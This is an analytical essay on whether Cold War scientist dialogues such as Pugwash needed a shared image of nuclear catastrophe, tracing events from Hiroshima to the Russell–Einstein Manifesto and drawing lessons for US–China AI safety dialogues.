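# Do scientist dialogues between rival states need a shared image of catastrophe?

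## What the claim says and how cases can test it

A scientist dialogue is a series of meetings at which scientists from rival states, attending as individuals, discuss a danger that both states help to create. The best-known one began in July 1957 in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. According to Project Syndicate's *AI's Pugwash Moment*, 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met there to discuss nuclear weapons. They were responding to the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, a 1955 appeal against nuclear war. The meetings continued as the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, and the organisation shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. In July 2026, according to Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026), it helped to organise a conference on artificial intelligence (AI) and nuclear war in the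 grounds of Castel Gandolfo, the papal estate outside Rome.

Diplomats call such meetings Track II, meaning unofficial talks between citizens of rival states, often with their governments' knowledge. Jones (2015), in *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, traces the label to Joseph Montville, an American foreign service officer who wrote in 1981 of "unofficial, informal interaction between members of adversarial groups or nations". Pugwash was already 24 years old by then. Track II participants may keep close contacts with officials so long as they speak in a personal capacity, as Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) explain in *International AI safety dialogues*. The Soviet members of Pugwash were closer to their government than the Americans were to theirs. Such contacts give the talks a route into policy. Global Brief's *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (2015) credits Pugwash and the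 Dartmouth Conferences, another unofficial series between Americans and Soviets, with ideas that ended up in Cold War arms control agreements. Chinese and Western AI scientists have met since 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which produced the Beijing statement of 2024. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, presents these dialogues as a similar exchange for a new technology.

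One explanation for the Cold War meetings is that both sides pictured the same disaster. At first that was the destroyed city of Hiroshima. Hydrogen bombs then added fallout, the radioactive material that settles after a nuclear explosion, sometimes far away. In the 1980s, scientists predicted a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would darken and cool the Earth. The explanation bears on AI because nobody has yet seen an AI catastrophe on that scale. If a shared picture was a precondition for starting or sustaining the dialogue, American and Chinese scientists may have little to build on until a disaster happens, but if it only helped, they need not wait for one.

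### The parts of a shared image

A shared image of catastrophe is a concrete picture of a disaster that both sides hold, and that each knows the other holds. This definition combines content, vividness and mutual knowledge, and rivals can have any of these without the others.

The content of an image of catastrophe is what people picture. "Nuclear war" has meant a single ruined city, poisoned rain far from any target, and failed harvests across a hemisphere, each of which suggests different remedies. Images of AI catastrophe vary even more. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) lists financial markets frozen by cascading failures, autonomous weapons that cross agreed limits, and loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop them. An American and a Chinese scientist may both sign a statement about AI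 catastrophe while thinking of different items on that list. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford University's centre for international security, argues that AI danger looks more like nuclear winter than like the sudden nuclear attack it is usually compared to, and that the usual comparison invites the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race worse.

Vividness is how concrete and close an image of catastrophe feels. Hiroshima left photographs and survivors, whereas the idea of nuclear winter came from computer models. Kissinger and Allison (2023) call nuclear weapons tangible and the essence of AI "conceptual" in *The Path to AI Arms Control*.

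Mutual knowledge is the easiest part to overlook. If a physicist in Moscow privately fears hydrogen bombs, that fear gives a colleague in Chicago who doesn't know about it no reason to expect a useful conversation. Guest and colleagues describe how American and Chinese AI developers might both skip safety measures because each believes the other would not reciprocate, even though experts in both countries are worried.

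It also matters who holds the image, because scientists, leaders and publics can come to it at different times, or never. According to Kissinger and Allison, the scientists who had built the atomic bomb were horrified in 1945, while President Truman and his advisers had no workable idea of how the weapon fitted into the postwar order; leaders in Washington and Moscow grasped their own vulnerability only later, when each arsenal could survive an attack and destroy the attacker. The scientists' image may not be decisive, even in a scientist dialogue. Where a government controls passports and jobs, scientists need its permission to travel, so its leaders' view of the danger, or of a conference's propaganda value, can matter more than the scientists' own view. Publics matter less directly, by putting pressure on governments and giving standing to scientists who speak out.

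### Why a vivid danger might count for more

Three findings from psychology make the explanation plausible. In 1973, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described availability, the tendency to judge how likely an event is partly by how easily an example comes to mind. Paul Slovic and other risk researchers found that lay people rate a hazard as more serious the more dread it arouses, meaning the more uncontrollable, involuntary and catastrophic it seems. Expected deaths explain their ratings much less well. Slovic also wrote that people become numb to large numbers, so their concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims, and one person with a name and a face can move them more than a statistic. According to Kissinger and Allison, American intelligence estimated in 1962 that Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans even after a successful American first strike. If Slovic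 is right about numbness, that estimate should move people less than a photograph of one burned child in Hiroshima.

Direct tests of vividness in political matters are rarer. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised experiments on risks that most people have never experienced, one on cuts to science funding (1,007 participants) and one on cyberattacks against satellites (894). In each experiment, one group spent several minutes writing stories about their own lives under the scenario, with an AI system that had some information about their circumstances and suggested the next words. A second group read an expert-written story on the same issue. A third used the same writing tool on an unrelated subject, such as meeting a celebrity.

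The personalised stories made the risk feel closer. Against the ready-made story the gain was 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites, enough to lift an average participant to roughly the 64th percentile of the comparison group. Against the unrelated writing it was 0.80 and 0.90. Views on policy moved less evenly:

| | Closeness, against ready-made story | Closeness, against unrelated writing | Policy attitudes, against ready-made story | Policy attitudes, against unrelated writing |
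|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite cyberattack | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.67 |

So a danger can feel much nearer while opinion on what to do about it hardly changes. The figures in the two attitude columns are not strictly comparable across rows, because the satellite experiment used a longer set of questions. In the science-funding experiment, the ready-made story was about a girl whose cancer a new therapy cured, while the personalised stories were about a delayed appointment, so the stories differed in plot as well as vividness.

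Familiarity with the subject matters for the Cold War question. In the science-funding experiment, the gain in closeness over the ready-made story was 0.55 among people who knew little about the subject and 0.16 among those who knew more. The satellite results leaned the same way, though formal tests confirmed the difference only in the comparison with unrelated writing. Nuclear physicists and AI researchers know their subjects very well. If the pattern extends to them from online volunteers, which is a large extrapolation, a vivid picture should do least for the scientists and more for the publics and politicians around them.

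None of this directly addresses the decision to talk with a rival. Ashkinaze and colleagues measured how individuals felt about a risk to their own lives. The story had no adversary, and participants had no one else's image of the danger to consider. Fear of a nuclear attack is a reason both to talk to the other side and to build more missiles. The effect of small disasters is also ambiguous. In the comments on *AI Hiroshima (Does A Vivid Example Of Destruction Forestall Apocalypse?)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant argues that vivid and violent examples stick in the mind, and another objects that any disaster short of total catastrophe counts as evidence that disasters are recoverable. Both are guesses, but the objection is fair, and availability alone does not resolve it.

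### Three claims and the people who make them

Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* calls public arguments for such talks "extremely fuzzy" because they mention trust and common ground without explaining how either one changes what a state does. Arguments about shared images of catastrophe are similarly vague, and they tend to mix three different claims. The precondition claim is that scientists from rival states cannot begin or sustain a dialogue without a shared image. The help claim is that they can, but a shared image makes the dialogue more likely, longer or more productive. The product claim is that scientists come to share an image because they have been meeting.

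The precondition claim is the most dramatic of these, and the writers who come closest to making it are not discussing scientist dialogues. Yvette Cooper, then Britain's foreign secretary, argued in July 2026 that international agreement on nuclear matters "came only after the world saw the terrifying power" of the technology at Hiroshima, in an essay quoted in The Next Web's *UK’s Cooper warns of an AI ‘Hiroshima’ and calls for global rules*. She was writing about agreement between governments, and she argued that with AI the world must not wait for an equivalent. The historical point is also weaker than it sounds, because the world learned from Hiroshima that atomic weapons existed, so any agreement about them had to come afterwards, whatever caused it.

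Wilkinson and colleagues come closer to saying this. They argue that rapid progress on global AI governance "may only" become possible when the consequences of inaction grow too great to ignore, and they cite the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986 and the financial crisis of 2007–08 as disasters that made long-understood risks governable. But this is a hedged claim about binding rules. Their advice on experts suggests that dialogue does not require a shared disaster, since they want governments to build expert-to-expert networks before any crisis so that the networks are ready when one comes.

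The claim that a shared image of catastrophe helps dialogue has more defenders than the claim that dialogue needs one. Thomas Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, writes in GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) that a shared perception of threat "may be sufficient" to bring rivals into talks. He leaves open that they might talk for other reasons, and a perception of threat is less specific than an image of catastrophe. Kissinger and Allison give fear a large part in their history of arms control, but they also say that the superpowers found areas of shared interest even before they accepted mutual vulnerability, and they propose setting up an advisory group of American and Chinese scientists immediately. Project Syndicate's essay calls for a Pugwash for AI while conceding that AI's destructive capacity is "still more theoretical than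 real", so it cannot be treating a witnessed catastrophe as a precondition for such a body.

Organisers of AI dialogues mostly speak as if dialogue produces the shared image, which is the product claim. FAR's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) gives the purpose of the first International Dialogue on AI Safety as "to build a shared understanding of risks", which implies that this understanding did not yet exist. Guest and colleagues expect dialogues to raise concern about AI safety around the world, and they suggest that a published summary could create common knowledge that experts in both countries are worried. The meeting would then supply the mutual-knowledge part of a shared image. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) generalises from the Cold War that cooperation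 between rivals typically begins with sustained dialogue that builds mutual understanding. Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* reports that after the 2026 assembly at Castel Gandolfo, the physicist Brian Schmidt said that bringing the groups together "has clarified the risk". Most of these are statements of hope by people with a stake in dialogue, and a shared understanding of risks need not involve a shared image. They show that people make the product claim, but they do not show that it is true.

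### What a case can show

The precondition claim is the easiest of the three to refute, because one dialogue that began and lasted without a shared image would disprove it. The test depends on how strictly one reads "image". If any common worry counts, the claim becomes trivial, since scientists do not hold repeated meetings about a danger that none of them has noticed. If the two sides must hold identical pictures, almost every dialogue will look like a counterexample, and the claim becomes too easy to refute. A fair reading requires a particular disaster that people on both sides described in concrete terms before they met, along with some sign, such as a joint statement or an exchange of letters, that each knew of the other's view. The dates of the sources matter because participants who write memoirs decades later are apt to remember the fear as having come first.

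Such a counterexample can only come from dialogues that took place, because a dialogue that never happened cannot contradict a claim about a precondition. Picking cases because they turned out well is normally a mistake, and a reader's comment on *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns its author against this kind of "selecting on the dependent variable". The warning is sound for the help claim, because a collection of successes cannot show whether dialogues with a vivid image do better than dialogues without one.

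A case in which rival states shared an image of catastrophe but their scientists held no dialogue shows that the image is not enough. It would count against a literal reading of Greminger's sentence, but not against the claim that a shared image is a precondition. Such a case directs attention to what else was missing, such as permission to travel, a neutral host, or a government that saw some advantage in dialogue. Chatham House makes a similar point about cooperation on nuclear safety after Chernobyl, which it attributes partly to the visible disaster and partly to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which already existed as a place to negotiate.

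If the dialogue comes first and the shared image later, the precondition claim is wrong about how dialogues begin, though it might still explain why they last. The product claim gains some support, but only if the meetings themselves changed what people pictured. A bomb test or an accident in the intervening years could have had the same effect. US–Chinese talks on AI and national security are a small example of how hard such evidence is to interpret. At Brookings (2025), the head of the American delegation said that participants had found early on that they lacked common definitions, and that the two teams then wrote a glossary together. The talks clearly built a shared vocabulary, but that doesn't establish that they built a shared image of catastrophe. People can also picture the same disaster without agreeing on terms.

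The claim that a shared image of catastrophe helps is the hardest to test, because almost any history is compatible with a little help. Evidence for it would include a visible change soon after a new image appears, such as different people taking part or one side accepting a proposal it had refused, along with records connecting the change to the image. A single case can help trace such a connection, but it is poor evidence of how much the image mattered. The start of Pugwash twelve years after Hiroshima doesn't show whether the image was a precondition or merely helped, since one would expect the same sequence either way.

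## Hiroshima without dialogue, 1945 to 1953

Soviet and Western scientists held no dialogue about the bomb for the first eight of the twelve years between Hiroshima and Pugwash. Some Western physicists had a concrete picture of nuclear war from the start, and many wanted to act on it. It is much harder to establish whether anyone in the Soviet Union had the same picture.

### What people in the West knew

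A few physicists imagined the destruction of a city before any atomic bomb existed. In a 1940 memorandum, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees from Nazism working in England, told the British government that one bomb would probably destroy the centre of a big city, and that the wind could carry lethal radioactivity for miles. In *Out of the nuclear shadow*, the physicist Zia Mian (2015) calls the memorandum "stunningly accurate".

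In June 1945 a committee in Chicago, chaired by James Franck, urged the US government not to use the atomic bomb against civilians and called for international control of nuclear energy. Its members worked for the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the bomb. Joseph Rotblat, who had also worked on the bomb and later helped to found Pugwash, credits most of the text of the Franck Report to Eugene Rabinowitch in *The Early Days of Pugwash* (2001). The committee wrote that science could promise no efficient protection against such bombs and that, without a world authority, only a specific agreement could divert nations from a path to "total mutual destruction". They sent the report to the secretary of war in secret. So two months before Hiroshima, some people already pictured nuclear war between states, and not just one ruined city, but there were very few of them.

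The American public formed its picture of Hiroshima later and in pieces. President Truman described the bomb in tons of TNT, and the photographs that the military released showed mushroom clouds and flattened districts much like those in other cities bombed during the war. In one poll that August, 85 per cent endorsed the bombing. *John Hersey Uncovers the Horror* (Blume, 2026) describes how the occupation authorities in Japan put Hiroshima off limits to foreign reporters and forbade the Japanese press to write about it. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, told a Senate committee that death from radiation was said to be "very pleasant". *The making of John Hersey's "Hiroshima"* (Ricketson, 2020) reports that the American military also confiscated Yoshito Matsushige's photographs of Hiroshima, which nobody could publish until 1952.

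Some reports of the devastation appeared before Hersey's. Literary Hub's *After Hiroshima and Nagasaki* credits Leslie Nakashima, who had gone to Hiroshima to look for his mother, with the first widespread report of its scale, filed on 27 August 1945. Nine days later the Australian journalist Wilfred Burchett described an "atomic plague" in London's *Daily Express*. The US Army's own account of the damage and injuries, the Manhattan Engineer District's *The Atomic Bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki*, is dated 29 June 1946. Blume's claim that Washington hid the magnitude of the event until Hersey wrote about it is therefore too strong, though none of these earlier reports had nearly as much effect as his.

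John Hersey's "Hiroshima" filled the entire 31 August 1946 issue of the *New Yorker*. In 31,000 words it followed six survivors from the explosion through the months afterwards. Newsstand copies sold out within an hour, an American radio network broadcast the full text over four evenings, and the book version sold more than 600,000 copies in its first year. Albert Einstein ordered 1,000 reprints and sent them to leading scientists. Hersey's readers had already seen the casualty figures, but he made the bombing vivid. One reviewer, Lewis Gannett, wrote that people had "swallowed statistics" about the bomb and forgotten them.

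Groves had read the article before publication and approved it with small changes. Blume suspects that he found it useful, because a frightening account of the American bomb might also frighten America's rivals. The records have gaps, but her guess is reasonable. Hersey wanted readers to conclude that nobody should use the weapon again, but a general could conclude from the same article that his country should have more of these weapons than any other.

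### What Moscow knew

Soviet investigators reached the bombed cities within days, before American experts did, according to The Japan Times (2015). In mid-September the Soviet embassy in Tokyo sent a second party, made up of a news agency correspondent, a former acting military attaché and a member of the naval staff. Their account, the Soviet Embassy in Japan's *Atomic Bomb* (1945), describes a scorched plain in Hiroshima with the concrete skeletons of 15 to 20 buildings, burned patients in a Red Cross hospital whose hair had fallen out, and the smell of corpses in Nagasaki. A Japanese doctor told them that victims' white blood cells fell from 8,000 per cubic centimetre (he presumably meant millimetre) to as few as 200, and that bleeding, fever and usually death followed.

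In *Clarifications on the Compilation [about the Atomic Bomb]* (1945), Ambassador Yakov Malik added translated Japanese newspaper articles and mentioned that a Soviet cameraman had filmed the ruins of Nagasaki. On 22 November 1945, Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov circulated the file to Stalin, to Lavrentiy Beria, who headed the Soviet bomb project, and to two other Soviet leaders, Georgy Malenkov and Anastas Mikoyan.

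The embassy party had not set out to alarm them, however. It began its account by accusing the Japanese press of exaggerating the bomb's force to excuse the surrender, and it treated the idea that the ruins were still dangerous as a rumour. Romei (2020), in *The Soviet Union and the Atomic Bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki*, argues that the aim from the beginning was to play down the American weapon, as Stalin wished to do while he hurried to build his own. She notes that the embassy sent no scientists and that someone marked passages in the margin. She says that none of these passages concerns harm to people, which is slightly overstated, since one records the destruction of everything living within a kilometre of the explosion and another mentions the injured in the hospital. But most of the marks are beside passages about buildings, gas tanks and protective clothing, so whoever made them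 seems to have been reading for military information.

An American naval doctor who travelled back to Tokyo with the party shared the Soviet scepticism, telling them that the Japanese were greatly exaggerating the bomb's effects.

Stalin's recorded remarks are political. The Open University's *How did the USSR react to the bombing of Hiroshima?* reproduces the American record of his conversation with Ambassador Averell Harriman on 8 August 1945. Stalin thought the bomb might give the Japanese a pretext for installing a government that could surrender. He agreed that it would be a great thing if the Allies could keep the bomb and apply it to peaceful purposes, but said the secret would have to be well kept, and mentioned that Soviet scientists had tried to make a bomb without success. He said nothing about the people in the city. He was speaking to the envoy of the only country that had the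 weapon, so the conversation is poor evidence of what he felt.

Soviet citizens learned far less. *How the USSR reacted to the atomic bombings of Japan*, from the state-backed Russian outlet Gateway to Russia, describes the newspaper coverage as dry and brief, with no account of the scale of the damage, and says that the leadership was secretly shocked. When Premier Malenkov said in 1954 that a third world war would destroy civilisation, TIME's *Facing the Facts* commented that Soviet citizens had been hearing for years that only capitalism would perish. Although the two outlets have opposite loyalties, they agree that the public knew little. Blume adds that people in the Soviet Union worked to debunk Hersey's article and smear its author, so some people there had evidently read it.

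The evidence is thinnest for Soviet scientists, who would have had to take part in any dialogue. According to the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, only Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the bomb project, and after August 1945 the other members of its Scientific-Technical Council could competently evaluate what Soviet spies obtained. These men understood the explosion well, but Romei writes that Soviet knowledge of what radiation did to survivors was very poor until the first Soviet test in 1949. Physicists who could calculate a blast wave could presumably imagine a destroyed city, but this is an inference from their training, not from a record of what they thought. They also had little chance to compare impressions with foreigners. Bukharin, in *Academic science and secrecy in the late Stalin period*, describes a regime of total secrecy and isolation in Soviet research,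 which some scholars resisted.

### Attempts at contact

Western scientists first tried to act on their picture of nuclear war through their own governments and publics, without meeting Soviet colleagues. American researchers formed groups that merged into the Federation of American Scientists and argued for international control in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which Rabinowitch edited. Rotblat traces the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946 to those debates. The report, an official American proposal, called for an international authority to develop atomic energy for peaceful use and for the disposal of all existing bombs once the parties had agreed on adequate controls. The Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists (1947), chaired by Einstein, wrote in January that there was "no secret" and "no defense", and promised that scientists would explain this to their fellow citizens.

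Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier and veteran presidential adviser, to present the American plan at the United Nations, and Baruch made it harder to accept. His additions included mandatory inspections under threat of sanctions, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. The punishments would be automatic, which went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). The Soviet Union would not be able to use its Security Council veto to block them. The United States would give up its own bombs only once the new authority could ensure that no other state was able to build any.

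Baruch presented the plan in June 1946, and the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved it on 31 December. The Soviet Union abstained, objecting that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. According to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's information office, the plan was dead by early 1947. Stalin and Molotov had followed the talks carefully, but according to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, they did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

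Hersey's article came out halfway through these negotiations and had no obvious effect on them. Mian attributes their failure to the United States refusing to give up its monopoly and the Soviet Union refusing to give up its right to make the weapon while the Americans had it. Neither position depends on ignorance of what happened in Hiroshima. A government that fully understood the destruction might have been even less willing to leave the bomb to its rival.

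American and Soviet scientists did address each other, but in print. Einstein called for a world government soon after the bombing, and TIME's *Einstein on Politics* quotes his proposal that the United States entrust the secret of the bomb to it. The Dish's *Einstein Writes* (2008) reproduces a passage from a second article, in 1947, in which he considered starting a world government without the Soviet Union if necessary. Four eminent Soviet scientists answered him that year in *New Times*, a Moscow magazine: Sergei Vavilov, the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, Alexander Frumkin, Abram Ioffe and Nikolai Semyonov. Einstein replied in 1948, and his committee printed both essays together as *Doctor Einstein's Mistaken Notions and A Reply to the Soviet Scientists* (Vavilov, Frumkin and colleagues, 1948).

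The four Soviet scientists treated world government as a cover for the supremacy of capitalist monopolies. Einstein answered that they opposed anarchy in the economy but defended it between states. The exchange was about sovereignty and offers little evidence of how either side pictured a nuclear war. It is also doubtful that the four could write freely. Vavilov's brother Nikolai, a geneticist, had died in a Soviet prison in 1943.

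Einstein had a similar experience in August 1948, when he sent a message to a congress in communist Poland. He wrote that only a supranational organisation with sole possession of atomic weapons could protect mankind from "unimaginable destruction and wanton annihilation". According to the Gisborne Herald's *Einstein Questions Warsaw Report* (1948), the Polish organisers left this out of the version they issued. They may have objected only to the remedy, but they also removed his description of the danger.

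Private approaches fared no better. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had warned President Roosevelt in 1944 that a "perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh any temporary advantage from the bomb. The Soviets approached Bohr in 1945, but as part of an espionage operation. The Cold War International History Project's *CWIHP Bulletin 4* (1994) discusses Beria's report to Stalin on the operation. An American law of 1799 also restricts private dealings with foreign governments, so Leo Szilard, another member of Franck's committee, asked his government for permission to write to Stalin. He ended up publishing his letter in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

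Some of those who feared the weapon most saw no point in talking to the Soviet Union. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell warned the House of Lords about the future hydrogen bomb in November 1945, three months after Hiroshima. Yet a few years later he wrote to Einstein that it was "useless to make any attempt whatever to conciliate Russia".

Rotblat writes that after the failure at the UN, once the arms race had begun, members of the American federation and its smaller British counterpart saw that they had to talk to scientists on the other side. This was impossible under Stalin, when Soviet and Western scientists had hardly any relations. Soon after Stalin died in March 1953, preparations began for a conference that would include Soviet scientists. Rotblat and Rabinowitch met several times to plan it, and by 1955 they had an agenda.

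### A missing picture or a missing permission

Both sides may have had the image of catastrophe while politics kept their scientists apart, in which case a shared image is not enough to produce a dialogue. Or censorship may have kept the image from being shared, in which case the period is no evidence against the idea that a shared image produces dialogue. Neither reading could refute the claim that dialogue requires a shared image, because there was no dialogue in these years.

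Evidence from the top of the Soviet state gives the first reading some support. By the end of 1945 Stalin and four of his closest associates had an eyewitness description of both cities, and Kurchatov's circle could work out the physics for themselves. But the description came with assurances that the Japanese were exaggerating, and few people saw it. Mutual knowledge was even weaker. An American physicist who wondered whether his Soviet colleagues shared his fears could read the letter to Einstein, but he would have learned only what they were prepared to say about capitalism. So there was no shared image in the full sense, and the second reading fits the facts better.

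A freer press would not have been enough to bring the scientists together, though. Even if every member of the Soviet Academy had received one of Einstein's reprints, they would still have needed their government's permission to meet him. Semyonov signed a public rebuke of Einstein in 1947, but Rotblat names him among the Soviet scientists who later took part in Pugwash. By then the Soviet government had changed and the hydrogen bomb had been developed, so his case alone does not show how much each change mattered.

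Rotblat's dates favour the change of government as the explanation. If he and Rabinowitch began their preparations soon after March 1953, they probably did so before the American hydrogen-bomb test of March 1954 gave the world a new picture of nuclear war. This evidence is not firm, because Rotblat was writing almost half a century later and gives no date for the first of these meetings, and the two events were only a year apart. He also mentions no invitation that Moscow turned down while Stalin was alive, so "impossible" may partly describe what Western scientists assumed. Both men lived in the West, so Stalin's death can explain why they thought a conference had become worth planning, but not why the new Soviet leaders would want to send anyone to it.

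## Fallout, the Russell–Einstein Manifesto and the first Pugwash conference

The years from 1954 to 1957 offer the best evidence that scientists from rival states need a shared image of catastrophe before they can talk. An American bomb test gave the world a new picture of nuclear war. Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein signed an appeal based on that picture, and two years later the conference they had called for met with Soviet scientists present. This sequence fits the claim well, but some of the links between the events are weak, and some of the planning may have begun before the test.

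### From the Bikini test to Russell's broadcast

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its yield of 15 megatons was about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The Americans had first tested a hydrogen weapon in 1952 (Kraft and Sachse 2020, *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*), but the 1954 test had victims whom the world heard about. Spaulding (2025) reports in *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* that fallout spread over more than 10,000 people in the Marshall Islands. It also fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, with 23 men aboard. Rotblat (1998) writes in *Bertrand Russell and the Pugwash Movement* that one of them later died from the radiation.

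Six weeks after the test, Joseph Rotblat explained the new weapon on a BBC television programme, where he met Russell. He gave the official account of a two-stage bomb. A fission explosion, which splits heavy atoms as the Hiroshima bomb did, produced heat that made light atoms fuse and release far more energy. Fusion leaves little radioactive debris, so Rotblat told viewers that blast and heat had grown a thousandfold since Hiroshima while radioactivity had barely increased.

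Some months later he met Yasushi Nishiwaki, a Japanese scientist who had measured the radioactivity on the *Lucky Dragon*. The measurements did not fit a two-stage bomb. Rotblat gradually concluded that the bomb must have had a third stage, in which fast neutrons from the fusion split atoms in layers of uranium-238. This extra fission would increase the radioactivity by nearly the same factor as the blast and heat. In *The Early Days of Pugwash* he adds that the American authorities were trying to conceal it.

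Rotblat's deduction mattered because a "dirty" hydrogen bomb could kill people far downwind, in countries that nobody had attacked, whereas a "clean" one would kill people in and around its target, much as a bigger Hiroshima bomb would. He published his finding after the US Atomic Energy Commission had implied that the tests posed no health hazard, and despite the British government's attempt to stop him. He had kept Russell informed of his investigation, and he remembered Russell growing more and more agitated.

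Russell put his fears into a radio talk, "Man's Peril", which the BBC broadcast on 23 December 1954 to an estimated seven million people, according to Nickerson's *Taking a Stand* (2013). He drew on scientists and military strategists to describe a hydrogen-bomb war. McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* notes that he regarded an authoritative scientific statement of the likely effects as a first step towards averting such a war. Prominent scientists wrote to him afterwards. In January 1955 the German physicist Max Born suggested that Nobel prizewinners from several countries should sign a statement in the spirit of the broadcast, though he found the talk itself "only a general warning". Until then Russell had been thinking of having neutral governments approach both blocs.

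These letters are valuable evidence for the claim that a shared image helps. Their writers had just taken in a particular description of catastrophe, and they responded by proposing that scientists act together across borders. But Born wrote from West Germany, and the most prominent Communist among the correspondents, the physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, wrote from France, so we can't learn from the letters what anyone in Moscow felt.

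### The picture in the manifesto

Russell drafted the statement and sent it to Einstein. The signed copy reached Russell just after he learned that Einstein had died, in April 1955. On 9 July he read the statement to a packed press conference at Caxton Hall in London. The other nine signatories were the physicists Born, Joliot-Curie, Percy Bridgman, Leopold Infeld, Cecil Powell, Hideki Yukawa and Rotblat, the chemist Linus Pauling and the geneticist Hermann Muller.

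In *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), which Pugwash reproduces, Russell starts from what the public still pictured, the obliteration of cities. One atomic bomb could destroy Hiroshima, and one hydrogen bomb could destroy London, New York or Moscow. He called the loss of such cities "one of the minor disasters", since the world might recover from it in a few centuries, and considered fallout worse. A bomb 2,500 times as powerful as the one used on Hiroshima could now be built. If it exploded near the ground or under water, it would send radioactive particles into the upper air, and they would sink back as "a deadly dust or rain", like the dust that had fallen on the Japanese fishermen. If many such bombs exploded, Russell feared "universal death", sudden for a minority and slow for everyone else.

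Russell led readers from a ruined city to radioactive fallout, and then to human extinction. People had seen ruined cities, and the crew of one boat had suffered fallout on a small scale, but nobody had seen extinction. For that Russell relied on experts, and he reported their views carefully. Nobody knew how far the particles might spread, and none of the experts would say that the worst results were certain, only that they were possible.

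He also claimed that the experts' views did not seem to depend on their politics, and that "the men who know most are the most gloomy". This mattered to the argument because a reader in either bloc who believed it would have had some reason to think that the other side's experts were afraid too. But it oversimplified scientific opinion. Rotblat recalls that scientists close to the American and British governments generally played down the effects of fallout from tests. Lord Cherwell, who had been Churchill's scientific adviser during the war, attacked Rotblat in the House of Lords for saying that even small doses of radiation carried a cancer risk. That dispute was about testing, not war, but a scientist's position in it had something to do with his ties to government.

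Russell also saw that the size of the danger made it hard to imagine. The word "mankind", he wrote, "feels vague and abstract", and people scarcely grasped that they, their children and their grandchildren might die in agony. He therefore addressed readers as individuals with families and as members of a biological species. He did this partly to make the danger vivid and partly to avoid Cold War divisions, since people on both sides belonged to the same species. He promised to say nothing that would appeal to one group rather than another, and the three cities he named belonged to the three countries that then had nuclear weapons. A Soviet physicist could accept all of this without conceding anything about capitalism, which he could not have done with Einstein's 1947 plan for a world government.

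The proposed remedy was less neutral. Russell argued that a ban on hydrogen bombs would not survive the outbreak of war, because both sides would start making them again, so mankind had to give up war itself and accept limits on national sovereignty. He negotiated the wording with Joliot-Curie through intermediaries, but some differences remained. The published text has three notes. Joliot-Curie wanted to renounce war "as a means of settling differences between States", which presumably left room for revolutions and wars of liberation, and he wanted any limits on sovereignty to be agreed by all and in the interests of all. Muller wanted a balanced reduction of all armaments. None of the notes concerns fallout or universal death. A Communist and a staunch anti-Communist could sign the same description of the disaster while openly disagreeing about politics, which makes the manifesto one of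 the clearest cases of a shared image in the period.

The eleven signatories shared this image, but only Infeld, a Pole, came from a Communist country. Russell had invited scientists from the Soviet Union, China and India, and none of them signed. Rotblat says only that they had "various reasons". So an American physicist who read the manifesto in July 1955 could not have learned from it what his Soviet colleagues thought.

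Some Western scientists who feared the bomb also did not want to sign the manifesto, including Niels Bohr and the German chemist Otto Hahn. Nickerson finds that some scientists thought it wrong for their profession to take a public political stand. Hahn instead joined Born in organising a similar warning, the Mainau Declaration. They had planned to choose signatories as neutral as possible between East and West, but on Infeld's advice they gave up that plan and sought only non-Communist Westerners. Much the same fear led to both appeals, and Born signed both, but only the Russell–Einstein Manifesto crossed the Cold War divide.

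### Earlier plans and the cancelled Delhi meeting

Rotblat and Eugene Rabinowitch were already preparing their own conference, and the scientists at Pugwash used their agenda. Rotblat wrote in 2001 that the two men had begun soon after Stalin's death. If so, neither the fallout at Bikini nor the manifesto gave them the idea.

Rotblat's 1998 account is less definite. He describes a correspondence about a conference, without saying when it started, and writes that scientists had to wait for the end of the Stalin regime "in the mid-fifties" before they could make contact. He may have been vague about when the regime ended. But some of the planning could have followed the Bikini test, and the first agenda item, the hazards of nuclear energy in war and peace, is what one would expect after it. Rotblat himself credits Russell with starting Pugwash. The two planners' efforts count against the narrow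 idea that scientists needed the new picture of fallout before they would want a conference. But both planners knew about Hiroshima, so their efforts leave open whether scientists needed some picture of nuclear war.

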